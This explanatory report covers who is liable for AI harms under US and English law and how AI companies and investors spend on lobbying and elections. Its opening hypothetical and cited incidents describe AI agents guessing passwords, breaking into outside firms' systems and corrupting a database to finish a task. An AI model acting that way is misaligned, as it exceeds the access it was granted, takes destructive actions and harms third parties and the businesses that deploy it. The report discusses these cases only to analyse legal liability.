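# Lobbying against AI regulation and who is liable for AI harms: developers, deployers or users

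## Who is in the AI supply chain and how law assigns blame

The law on liability for AI harms determines who must pay when an AI system injures someone, damages property or causes a financial loss. That may be the company that trained the AI model, the business that put it to use or the person who gave it an instruction. If none of them is responsible, the victim bears the loss. Technology companies spend heavily to influence these rules and AI law in general. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Congress was still drafting liability bills in October 2026. It was also unclear then whether the company that built a model or the business that used it was to blame when an AI system acted on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent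 blame unclear*.

### A coat, a chatbot and a broken database

In a hypothetical case, an online clothing retailer wants an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little human direction. The retailer rents a model from an AI company instead of training its own, writes instructions for it, and connects it to the shop's order records, its email and the web. A customer tells the agent to get a sold-out coat by Friday, whatever it takes. The agent finds one in stock at a warehouse firm that has no dealings with the retailer. It guesses a password, enters the firm's stock system to reserve the coat, and corrupts the database in the process. Repairs cost the firm $30,000, and it loses another $70,000 in orders while the system is down.

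According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian wanted to get into a fitness class that was already full, and an AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and gave its user another customer's place. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

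In the terms lawyers and legislators use, the developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system. The deployer is the business or public body that puts the system to use or offers it to others, and the user is whoever gives it instructions.

| Party | Role | What it can see | What it can control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Developer | Training data, test results, the requests that reach its servers | How it trains and tests the model, what safeguards it adds, who may rent it |
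| Retailer | Deployer | Its own instructions, the agent's connections, the record of each conversation | Which systems the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval |
| Customer | User | A chat window | The wording of the request |
| Warehouse firm | Victim | Damaged records and traces of a break-in | Its own passwords and backups |

The developer may know little about what a particular retailer has connected its model to, and the retailer can't inspect how the model was trained. According to Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, this makes things difficult for courts because the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. In this example, the customer wanted a coat and never mentioned a break-in, and the AI company had never heard of the warehouse firm. Outsiders will also struggle to trace the damage to a particular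 design choice, partly because full information about how companies manage these risks is not public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Real supply chains are often longer. A cloud company may host the model, and a software firm may build the agent and sell it to the retailer. They can also be shorter. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public, so it is both developer and deployer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, change the table most. If the retailer had downloaded such a model and run it on its own machines, the developer would see none of the requests and could not cut the retailer off.

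The warehouse firm can't sue the AI agent because the agent is not a legal person, and it has no money to pay damages. A court would have to assign all the fault to people or companies. But when Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of AI harm, 36% initially assigned some of the fault to the AI system.

### Who pays under each rule

The contract between the developer and the retailer will probably decide most questions between them. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how software companies usually offer their products as-is and disclaim all liability in the terms of service. The developer may go further and ask the retailer for an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal bills. A large retailer might get one from the developer.

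The warehouse firm signed nothing, so none of this binds it, and its claim has to rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges developed case by case before legislatures began adding statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for injuries, deter harmful conduct and, in some cases, punish it.

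**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The warehouse firm would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others), that the defendant breached the duty, that the firm suffered a recognised kind of injury, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, the firm would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

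So whoever was careless pays. That is probably the retailer if it let its agent use the web without testing it or requiring a person to approve risky steps. If the AI company's own tests had shown the model guessing passwords and it rented the model out without a warning, the AI company faces liability too. The customer was perhaps unwise to say "whatever it takes", but few people would expect a request for a coat to lead to a break-in. If everyone took reasonable care, the warehouse firm bears the whole $100,000 loss. Even if a defendant was careless, the firm may struggle to recover the $70,000 of lost orders, because US courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses. Its claim would be stronger if the lost orders resulted from damage to its property, but it is unclear whether a corrupted database counts.

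English law is similar, with a complication. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under a senior judge, published a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises it as concluding that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of it. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the statement, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In the coat case, where a general-purpose model did something nobody had asked for, the first point could favour the developer and the second could count against it. Much would depend on whether a judge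 thought the break-in foreseeable, which becomes harder to deny with each similar incident.

**Product liability** makes those who make or sell a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. It covers damage to a third party's property as well as the buyer's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), so the warehouse firm need not have bought anything. The firm would have to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The court would examine the model rather than the developer's conduct. If a tendency to guess passwords is a defect, the AI company pays, even if its engineers were careful. The retailer is probably not liable under this rule, since it doesn't sell AI agents.

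However, a rented model may not count as a "product". Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that England's current statute would probably cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but not AI that is purely software. A revised EU directive, due to take effect in December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems, but it lets only individuals claim compensation, so it would not help a company like the warehouse firm.

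**Strict liability** is liability for harm regardless of how much care anyone took. Lawyers usually count US product liability as one form of it, although the victim must still prove a defect. Under a broader version without that requirement, the warehouse firm would need to show little more than that the agent caused the damage. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill of October 2026 would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so the AI company would pay for the warehouse firm's database. If a statute named deployers instead, the retailer would pay. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

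**Vicarious liability** is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, as an employer has for an employee. If a human clerk had carelessly damaged the warehouse firm's system while doing the retailer's business, the retailer would have to pay, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. If an AI agent had caused the damage instead, a vicarious liability claim would fail, at least in English law. Whittaker explains that AI is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does. The retailer would still be liable for an employee who acted wrongfully while using the agent. If a legislature treated AI agents like employees, the retailer would be the natural party to pay.

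The same $100,000 could therefore fall on the careless party, the model's seller, whichever company a statute names, the agent's "employer", or the warehouse firm.

### When several parties share the fault, and when a law removes the claim

Suppose the warehouse firm wins a negligence case over a $100,000 loss. The jury puts 98% of the fault on the retailer, 1% on the AI company, and 1% on the warehouse firm itself for its weak password. Then the retailer goes bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate the two main ways of dividing damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any responsible party pay the whole loss, and that party must recover the others' shares itself. The warehouse firm could collect $99,000 from the AI company, which is the full loss minus the warehouse firm's own $1,000 share. Under several liability, each responsible party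 pays only its own share, so the AI company owes $1,000 and the warehouse firm is unlikely to recover the retailer's $98,000.

Many US states use a rule in between, for instance applying joint and several liability only to defendants with more than half the fault. The choice of rule matters most when one defendant is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court might award), as an ordinary customer facing a claim of this size might well be.

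A legislature can also block the claim before a jury hears it. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Because US tort law is mostly state law, a broad federal statute could remove the warehouse firm's claim in all fifty states, while a narrower one would remove only parts of it. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under one version, an AI company that had published a safety plan and passed an outside audit would owe the warehouse firm nothing, even if a jury would have found it careless.

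### Liability and regulation

Courts settle liability after someone has been harmed, while regulation sets duties beforehand, which a company can breach without hurting anyone. Regulation might require the retailer to test its agent before release and keep records of the agent's actions. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or follow its own safety framework. Such a penalty goes to the state, so the warehouse firm would still need a tort claim to get its money back.

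Rules set in advance and liability also differ in who pays first. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers initially pay to comply with such rules, and typically pass the cost on to consumers. With liability, the victim bears the loss first and then has to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. A warehouse firm with lawyers may manage this, but someone who lost $200 probably won't try.

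Liability and regulation overlap in practice, because the prospect of a lawsuit can change behaviour in advance, much as a regulation does. The Trump administration has relied on this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That only works if somebody is liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg, in remarks relayed by Stanciuc, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Writing in Lawfare in 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung considered tort law important, but would probably choose regulation if forced to pick one, with tort law filling the gap until regulation arrives.

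### Why companies lobby over both

A liability rule determines who pays for harm. The cost of one corrupted database is small, but thousands of businesses may rent the same model, and Clyde & Co warn insurers that a single defect could produce claims from many of them at once. A developer therefore has a strong interest in rules that place responsibility on deployers and users, while a retailer that deploys the model has the opposite interest. The technology industry does not have one position on liability, because any rule that relieves one company of a cost shifts it to another company or to the victim.

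Regulation costs money too, but a company can often estimate the cost in advance, which is harder with a jury award. Regulation may even help a large developer against smaller rivals. Curl and Rozenshtein note that big companies absorb the cost of extensive testing requirements more easily. A company might therefore reasonably support a testing law and oppose a liability law, or accept regulation in exchange for a safe harbour.

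Companies spend money on these aims in two main ways, and the same company may use both. Lobbying is paid contact with officials. For example, a company's employee or a firm it hires might ask a legislator's staff to move responsibility from developers to deployers in a draft bill. Election spending is meant to affect who holds office. It includes donations to candidates and to super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

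## What technology companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The figure is public because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. These reports allow a rough comparison of companies, but they are much less useful for finding out what a company asked for or how much of its lobbying concerned AI.

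### What companies have to disclose

Roughly speaking, the Act treats people as lobbyists if they contact officials more than once for an employer or client and spend at least a fifth of the time they work for that employer or client on lobbying. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

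These thresholds are low, but a lot of paid influence falls outside the definition. A consultant who plans a campaign but never calls a congressional office doesn't have to register. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that pays Forbes Tate Partners to work on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate has not registered as TurbineOne's lobbyist, so nobody discloses the fees.

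A registered company reports a single total for its lobbying expenses every quarter. The total should include fees to outside firms, which separately report what each client paid them. The company also names its lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It picks issue codes from a fixed list and describes the specific issues under each code, with bill numbers if any.

The U.S. Senate (2026) publishes lobbying reports, including one in which Anthropic reported spending $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic chose the code CPI, for the computer industry, and under it listed "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Reliability, Infrastructure and National Security", along with export controls. It did not have to say whether it supported or opposed any policy, how it divided the money between those subjects, or which officials its lobbyists met. Other organisations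 with an interest in AI file under the codes for science or government, so counting AI lobbying requires searching the descriptions for keywords.

Federal figures also leave out most state lobbying. Each state has its own disclosure rules, and a company's federal total includes state lobbying only if the company chooses to use a definition from tax law. Anthropic used the Act's own definition, which excludes state lobbying. This is a serious gap for liability because tort law is mostly state law, so a company that wants to change who pays for AI harm has good reason to lobby in Sacramento or Albany.

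### Spending by company

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives the 2025 totals for Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the 2024 totals for Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic's 2024 total comes from techcom.pages.dev (2025) and its 2025 total from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The annual figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Raw Story's report of figures by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Most of the quarterly figures come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

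| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | less than in 2025 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | slightly more than in 2025 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | under 5.9 |
| Alphabet | about 14.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | under 5.9 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | under 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | part of 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | part of 7.5 |
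| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | part of 7.5 |

In the last column, the upper limit for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft is based on Meta's spending, which was the highest. The $7.5 million combines Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and is probably not on the same basis as the rest of the table.

Lobbying spending is growing mostly at the newer companies. Meta spent about $19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but only about three times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

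Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by a wider group of 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. (A subheading in Issue One's analysis gives this as the total for April to June alone, but the average of $230,000 a day matches only a six-month total.) Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, but healthcare companies as a group spend more than technology companies.

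Figures for Alphabet's lobbying spending vary widely between sources. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google and Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet. This is probably because Google's spending is spread over several legal entities. Bloomberg Government combines three of them for its Google total, and other sources may combine a different set. For 2025, the published totals for Alphabet differ by about $3.5 million, which is more than Anthropic spent on lobbying that year. Microsoft's totals also differ, but by less, perhaps for a similar reason.

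Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose 344% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Issue One reports 333%. Both used the same filings, but Axios seems to have rounded $1.56 million up to $1.6 million before calculating the increase.

### Outside firms and the risk of counting money twice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Those figures imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million.

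The missing $1.7 million is most likely fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which POGO added to its total. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI paid $330,000. Together they paid $820,000, and Nvidia also uses several firms. Fees of $1.7 million for all three companies in the next quarter would be somewhat high, but Anthropic had been hiring more firms.

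Anthropic's lobbying figures for the third quarter of 2025 differ in the same way, but by less. The company's own report gave $1.01 million, according to Legis1, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million.

If POGO did add outside fees, it probably counted some money twice, because a company's own total should already include them. If the gap in the third quarter of 2026 was also $1.7 million, the three companies' own reports would total about $5.8 million, which would be a better estimate of what they paid than POGO's figure. POGO's growth rates, including a 61% rise from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, may still be about right if it used the same method for every quarter.

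### How much Washington's lobbying firms earn from AI

Bloomberg Government tracks what outside lobbying firms earn from clients who want help with AI. It adds up the income in the firms' reports and excludes the reports that companies file for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reported that the firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025. They earned a record $37.2 million in the fourth, bringing the year's total to almost $130 million. Bloomberg Government puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.3 billion.

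The $130 million includes some money for lobbying on other issues, because lobbying firms don't have to divide their income by issue. If a client paid $100,000 for work on both AI and taxes, the whole $100,000 may count. Bloomberg Government also searched for broad keywords, including "big data", "smart glasses" and "autonomous vehicles". But the total leaves out the companies' own reports, and with them most of what the largest companies spend. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for lobbying on issues related to AI, but Oprysko puts its overall lobbying spending at nearly $2.4 million.

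Oprysko reported in June 2026 that, according to a later Bloomberg Government analysis, AI-related revenue passed $53 million in the first quarter of that year, 36% more than in the same quarter of 2025. This figure is not comparable with the earlier $37.2 million, so the two don't show that AI lobbying grew by more than 40% in three months. A 36% rise to $53 million means that firms earned about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37.2 million at the end of that year. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or its data between the two analyses, perhaps by searching for more keywords. The growth within each analysis is more trustworthy. Revenue grew 38% over the year to the end of 2025 in the first analysis, and 36% over the year to early 2026 in the second.

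### How many lobbyists there are

Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 in the second quarter, up from 88 in the first, and Meta had 86 in both quarters. Some lobbyists work for outside firms that represent two or more of the six companies.

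This count includes everyone who lobbied for the six companies, on any subject. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts lobbyists whose 2025 filings mentioned AI or related subjects such as autonomous systems and data centres. There were 3,570 of them, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists registered that year and 168% more than in 2022. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), a summary of the report, also gives a figure of 6,110 for 2025. That figure must measure something different, and may count a lobbyist again for each client.

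The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, had the most AI lobbyists in Public Citizen's tally, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, 51. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or corporate trade groups, so lawmakers probably hear about AI from businesses far more often than from anyone else. But the tally counts a lobbyist who raised AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else, and it does not sort lobbyists by what their clients wanted.

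### What the lobbying is about

A large share of the money has little to do with safety rules or liability. Nvidia, whose lobbying spending rose more than sevenfold in 2025, is the clearest case. It designs the chips on which most AI models run, and US export controls had kept it from selling its most advanced ones to China, at an estimated cost of $50 billion in sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that President Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December. This suggests that Nvidia was spending the money to get the controls removed, but it doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, since Nvidia's chief executive also met Trump several times and the administration had its own reasons to favour exports.

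Some of the spending also goes to lobbying on data centres. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon lobbied on issues including "data centers", "grid modernization" and "energy production", according to Spotlight PA (2026). Oracle, a cloud company, spent more than $2 million on lobbying that quarter, partly on policy about generating power for AI data centres. Public Citizen found 406 lobbyists who mentioned data centres in their 2025 filings, up from 78 in 2023.

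Other clients want to sell something to the government. Coretsu, a startup that makes AI tools for public agencies, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than either Anthropic or OpenAI paid outside firms for AI lobbying.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named the following subjects in their filings for the first half of 2026, according to Axios' summaries for the first quarter and the second:

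| Company | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |
| Anthropic | Government and military purchasing of AI, acceptable use policy, supply chain risk, national security, export controls, energy, permitting | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military purchasing, AI in health care |
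| Meta | Privacy, security, encryption, data flows across borders, children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled over the year to the first quarter of 2026. Some of its lobbying entries come from a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models the company would allow, so not all of the spending was on AI safety law.

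Liability is not among the subjects in the table, though OpenAI or Anthropic could have raised it under a broad heading such as "AI safety standards". For the second quarter of 2025, Axios (2025) listed two related subjects, "intermediary liability" for Meta and "Section 230" for Amazon. Intermediary liability concerns when a platform is legally responsible for what other people do with it. Section 230 is the US statute that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Both companies run large platforms and had reasons to care about these rules long before they sold AI, so the entries are weak evidence of lobbying over AI harms in particular.

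### Money on both sides

Companies' stances on AI regulation vary, and some favour more oversight, according to an article by POGO. Bria AI, an Israeli company and a client of the lobbying firm Radius Advocacy, has endorsed a Senate bill that would set out how people can sue AI companies for harm, Bloomberg Government reports. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says in the POGO article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which is too strong as a description of the lobbying totals.

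The music industry also pays for AI lobbying, often against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Bloomberg Government's $130 million total includes all of this spending, along with spending by the companies that musicians are suing.

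A better measure would separate spending for a rule from spending against it, but no study seems to do this for AI lobbying. A researcher could look for a company's public letters, testimony and statements on each bill named in its lobbying reports. This would show the company's positions but not how much it spent on each, because companies report only one total. It would also miss anything a company asked for in private. For example, Issue One alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to add immunity from child-safety and privacy claims to a Senate bill on children's online safety. If Meta did, its lobbying report would only have had to name the bill.

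## Election spending by AI companies and investors

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 US elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes this figure from Tech Influence Watch, the writer Molly White's tracker. Super PAC filings are more informative than lobbying reports because super PACs have to tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidates their ads supported or opposed, though they don't have to explain what they want from the winners.

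### How a donation becomes pressure

Federal law limits a person's donations to a candidate to a few thousand dollars per election and bars companies from giving to candidates, but a super PAC can accept $25 million from a person or a company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

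The super PAC's staff then choose which races to spend on. The AI groups copied their method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, then using it to punish candidates who want unwelcome regulation and reward allies or potential allies in both parties.

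Ads funded by AI super PACs often don't mention AI. American Mission, the Republican arm of the largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the Texas candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about technology investment to "defeat China". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". If the aim is to elect friendly legislators, the ads only have to persuade local voters, who may never learn that AI policy is the reason for the ads.

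If a super PAC spends millions against one sponsor of an AI bill, other legislators may decide not to sponsor one, and the super PAC need not spend anything against them. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, so a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

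### The main groups and their donors

| Group | Main known donors | Reported money | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | More than $140 million raised by April 2026 | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | $65 million | State politicians who are friendly to the AI industry |
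| Public First and Public First Action | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | About $15 million spent on one House race | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | $11.7 million raised | Tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies |

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Its backers include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz has also published principles on AI liability. The network's main demand is a national rulebook for AI, which could affect liability by preempting state tort claims.

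The network announced the $140 million total itself, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Stan reports that it ended the election with just over $20 million. It can't have spent all of the other $120 million on congressional races, since all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on them. Some of the money may have been pledges that never arrived. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Leading the Future also paid for state campaigns, including support for Byron Donalds's run for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). Some of the spending is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through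 newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules.

Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI is involved. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has not given to any super PAC and that the Brockmans' donations are personal. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of Leading the Future's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". OpenAI's staff are also divided. Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports the opposite side.

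Meta has concentrated on state elections, where a few hundred thousand dollars goes further than in a race for Congress. Its committees include the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and one for California. The $79 million total covers only House and Senate races, so it excludes this spending.

Public First began some months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, and stipulated that the group could not spend it on elections. The gift may still support election spending indirectly, because covering a group's public education work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of its donors, so outsiders can't check whether this happens. Despite their rivalry, both networks favour some rules, such as protections for children. They disagree most about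 whether federal law should override state law.

Donors on each side say they are acting on principle. Brockman told WIRED that the aim was to shape AI policy, not to help a party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. But the Brockmans also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC. Leading the Future told Curi that any AI law will need 60 Senate votes, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation.

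The Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, objects to both sides' spending. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, and argues that a very small number of people with a direct financial interest are buying influence over how government regulates them. This argument applies to Anthropic as much as to Andreessen, since Anthropic would be subject to the rules it is asking for. It applies less well to donors such as Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who told Curi that the motive was to stop a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" from silencing politicians.

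### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI developers. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge used FEC records to calculate a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Even that is about 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

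Some of the attack ads were about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data analysis company whose software US immigration authorities use. This was awkward because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backs Leading the Future. But Manhattan Democrats were probably more receptive to this argument than they would have been to opposition to AI safety rules.

Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Lasher, however, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Asked about the result, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

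Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks on Bores had backfired. Calvin said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may well have helped, and Bores also thought the spending had drawn attention to AI. But Public First's $15 million of support explains his rise in the polls at least as well. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and its candidate still lost, so the race is poor evidence that either side's money decides elections.

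### Results in November

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. The table shows how the AI groups did in the closer races, based on results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. All the candidates in the table are Republicans.

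| Race | Group and side | Spending | Result for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.1 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $509,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
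| Colorado 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques in the primary | $960,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers | just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins | $810,000 | Lost |
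| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall | $81,000 | Lost |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

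In these races, Leading the Future's candidates lost both times, Public First was on the winning side in two of three, Guardrails Alliance won its one race and Alliance for a Better Future lost all four. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, another group that backs candidates who support regulation, won all six of its races. The record of Meta's committees is unclear, partly because each state keeps its own election filings.

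### Whether the money worked

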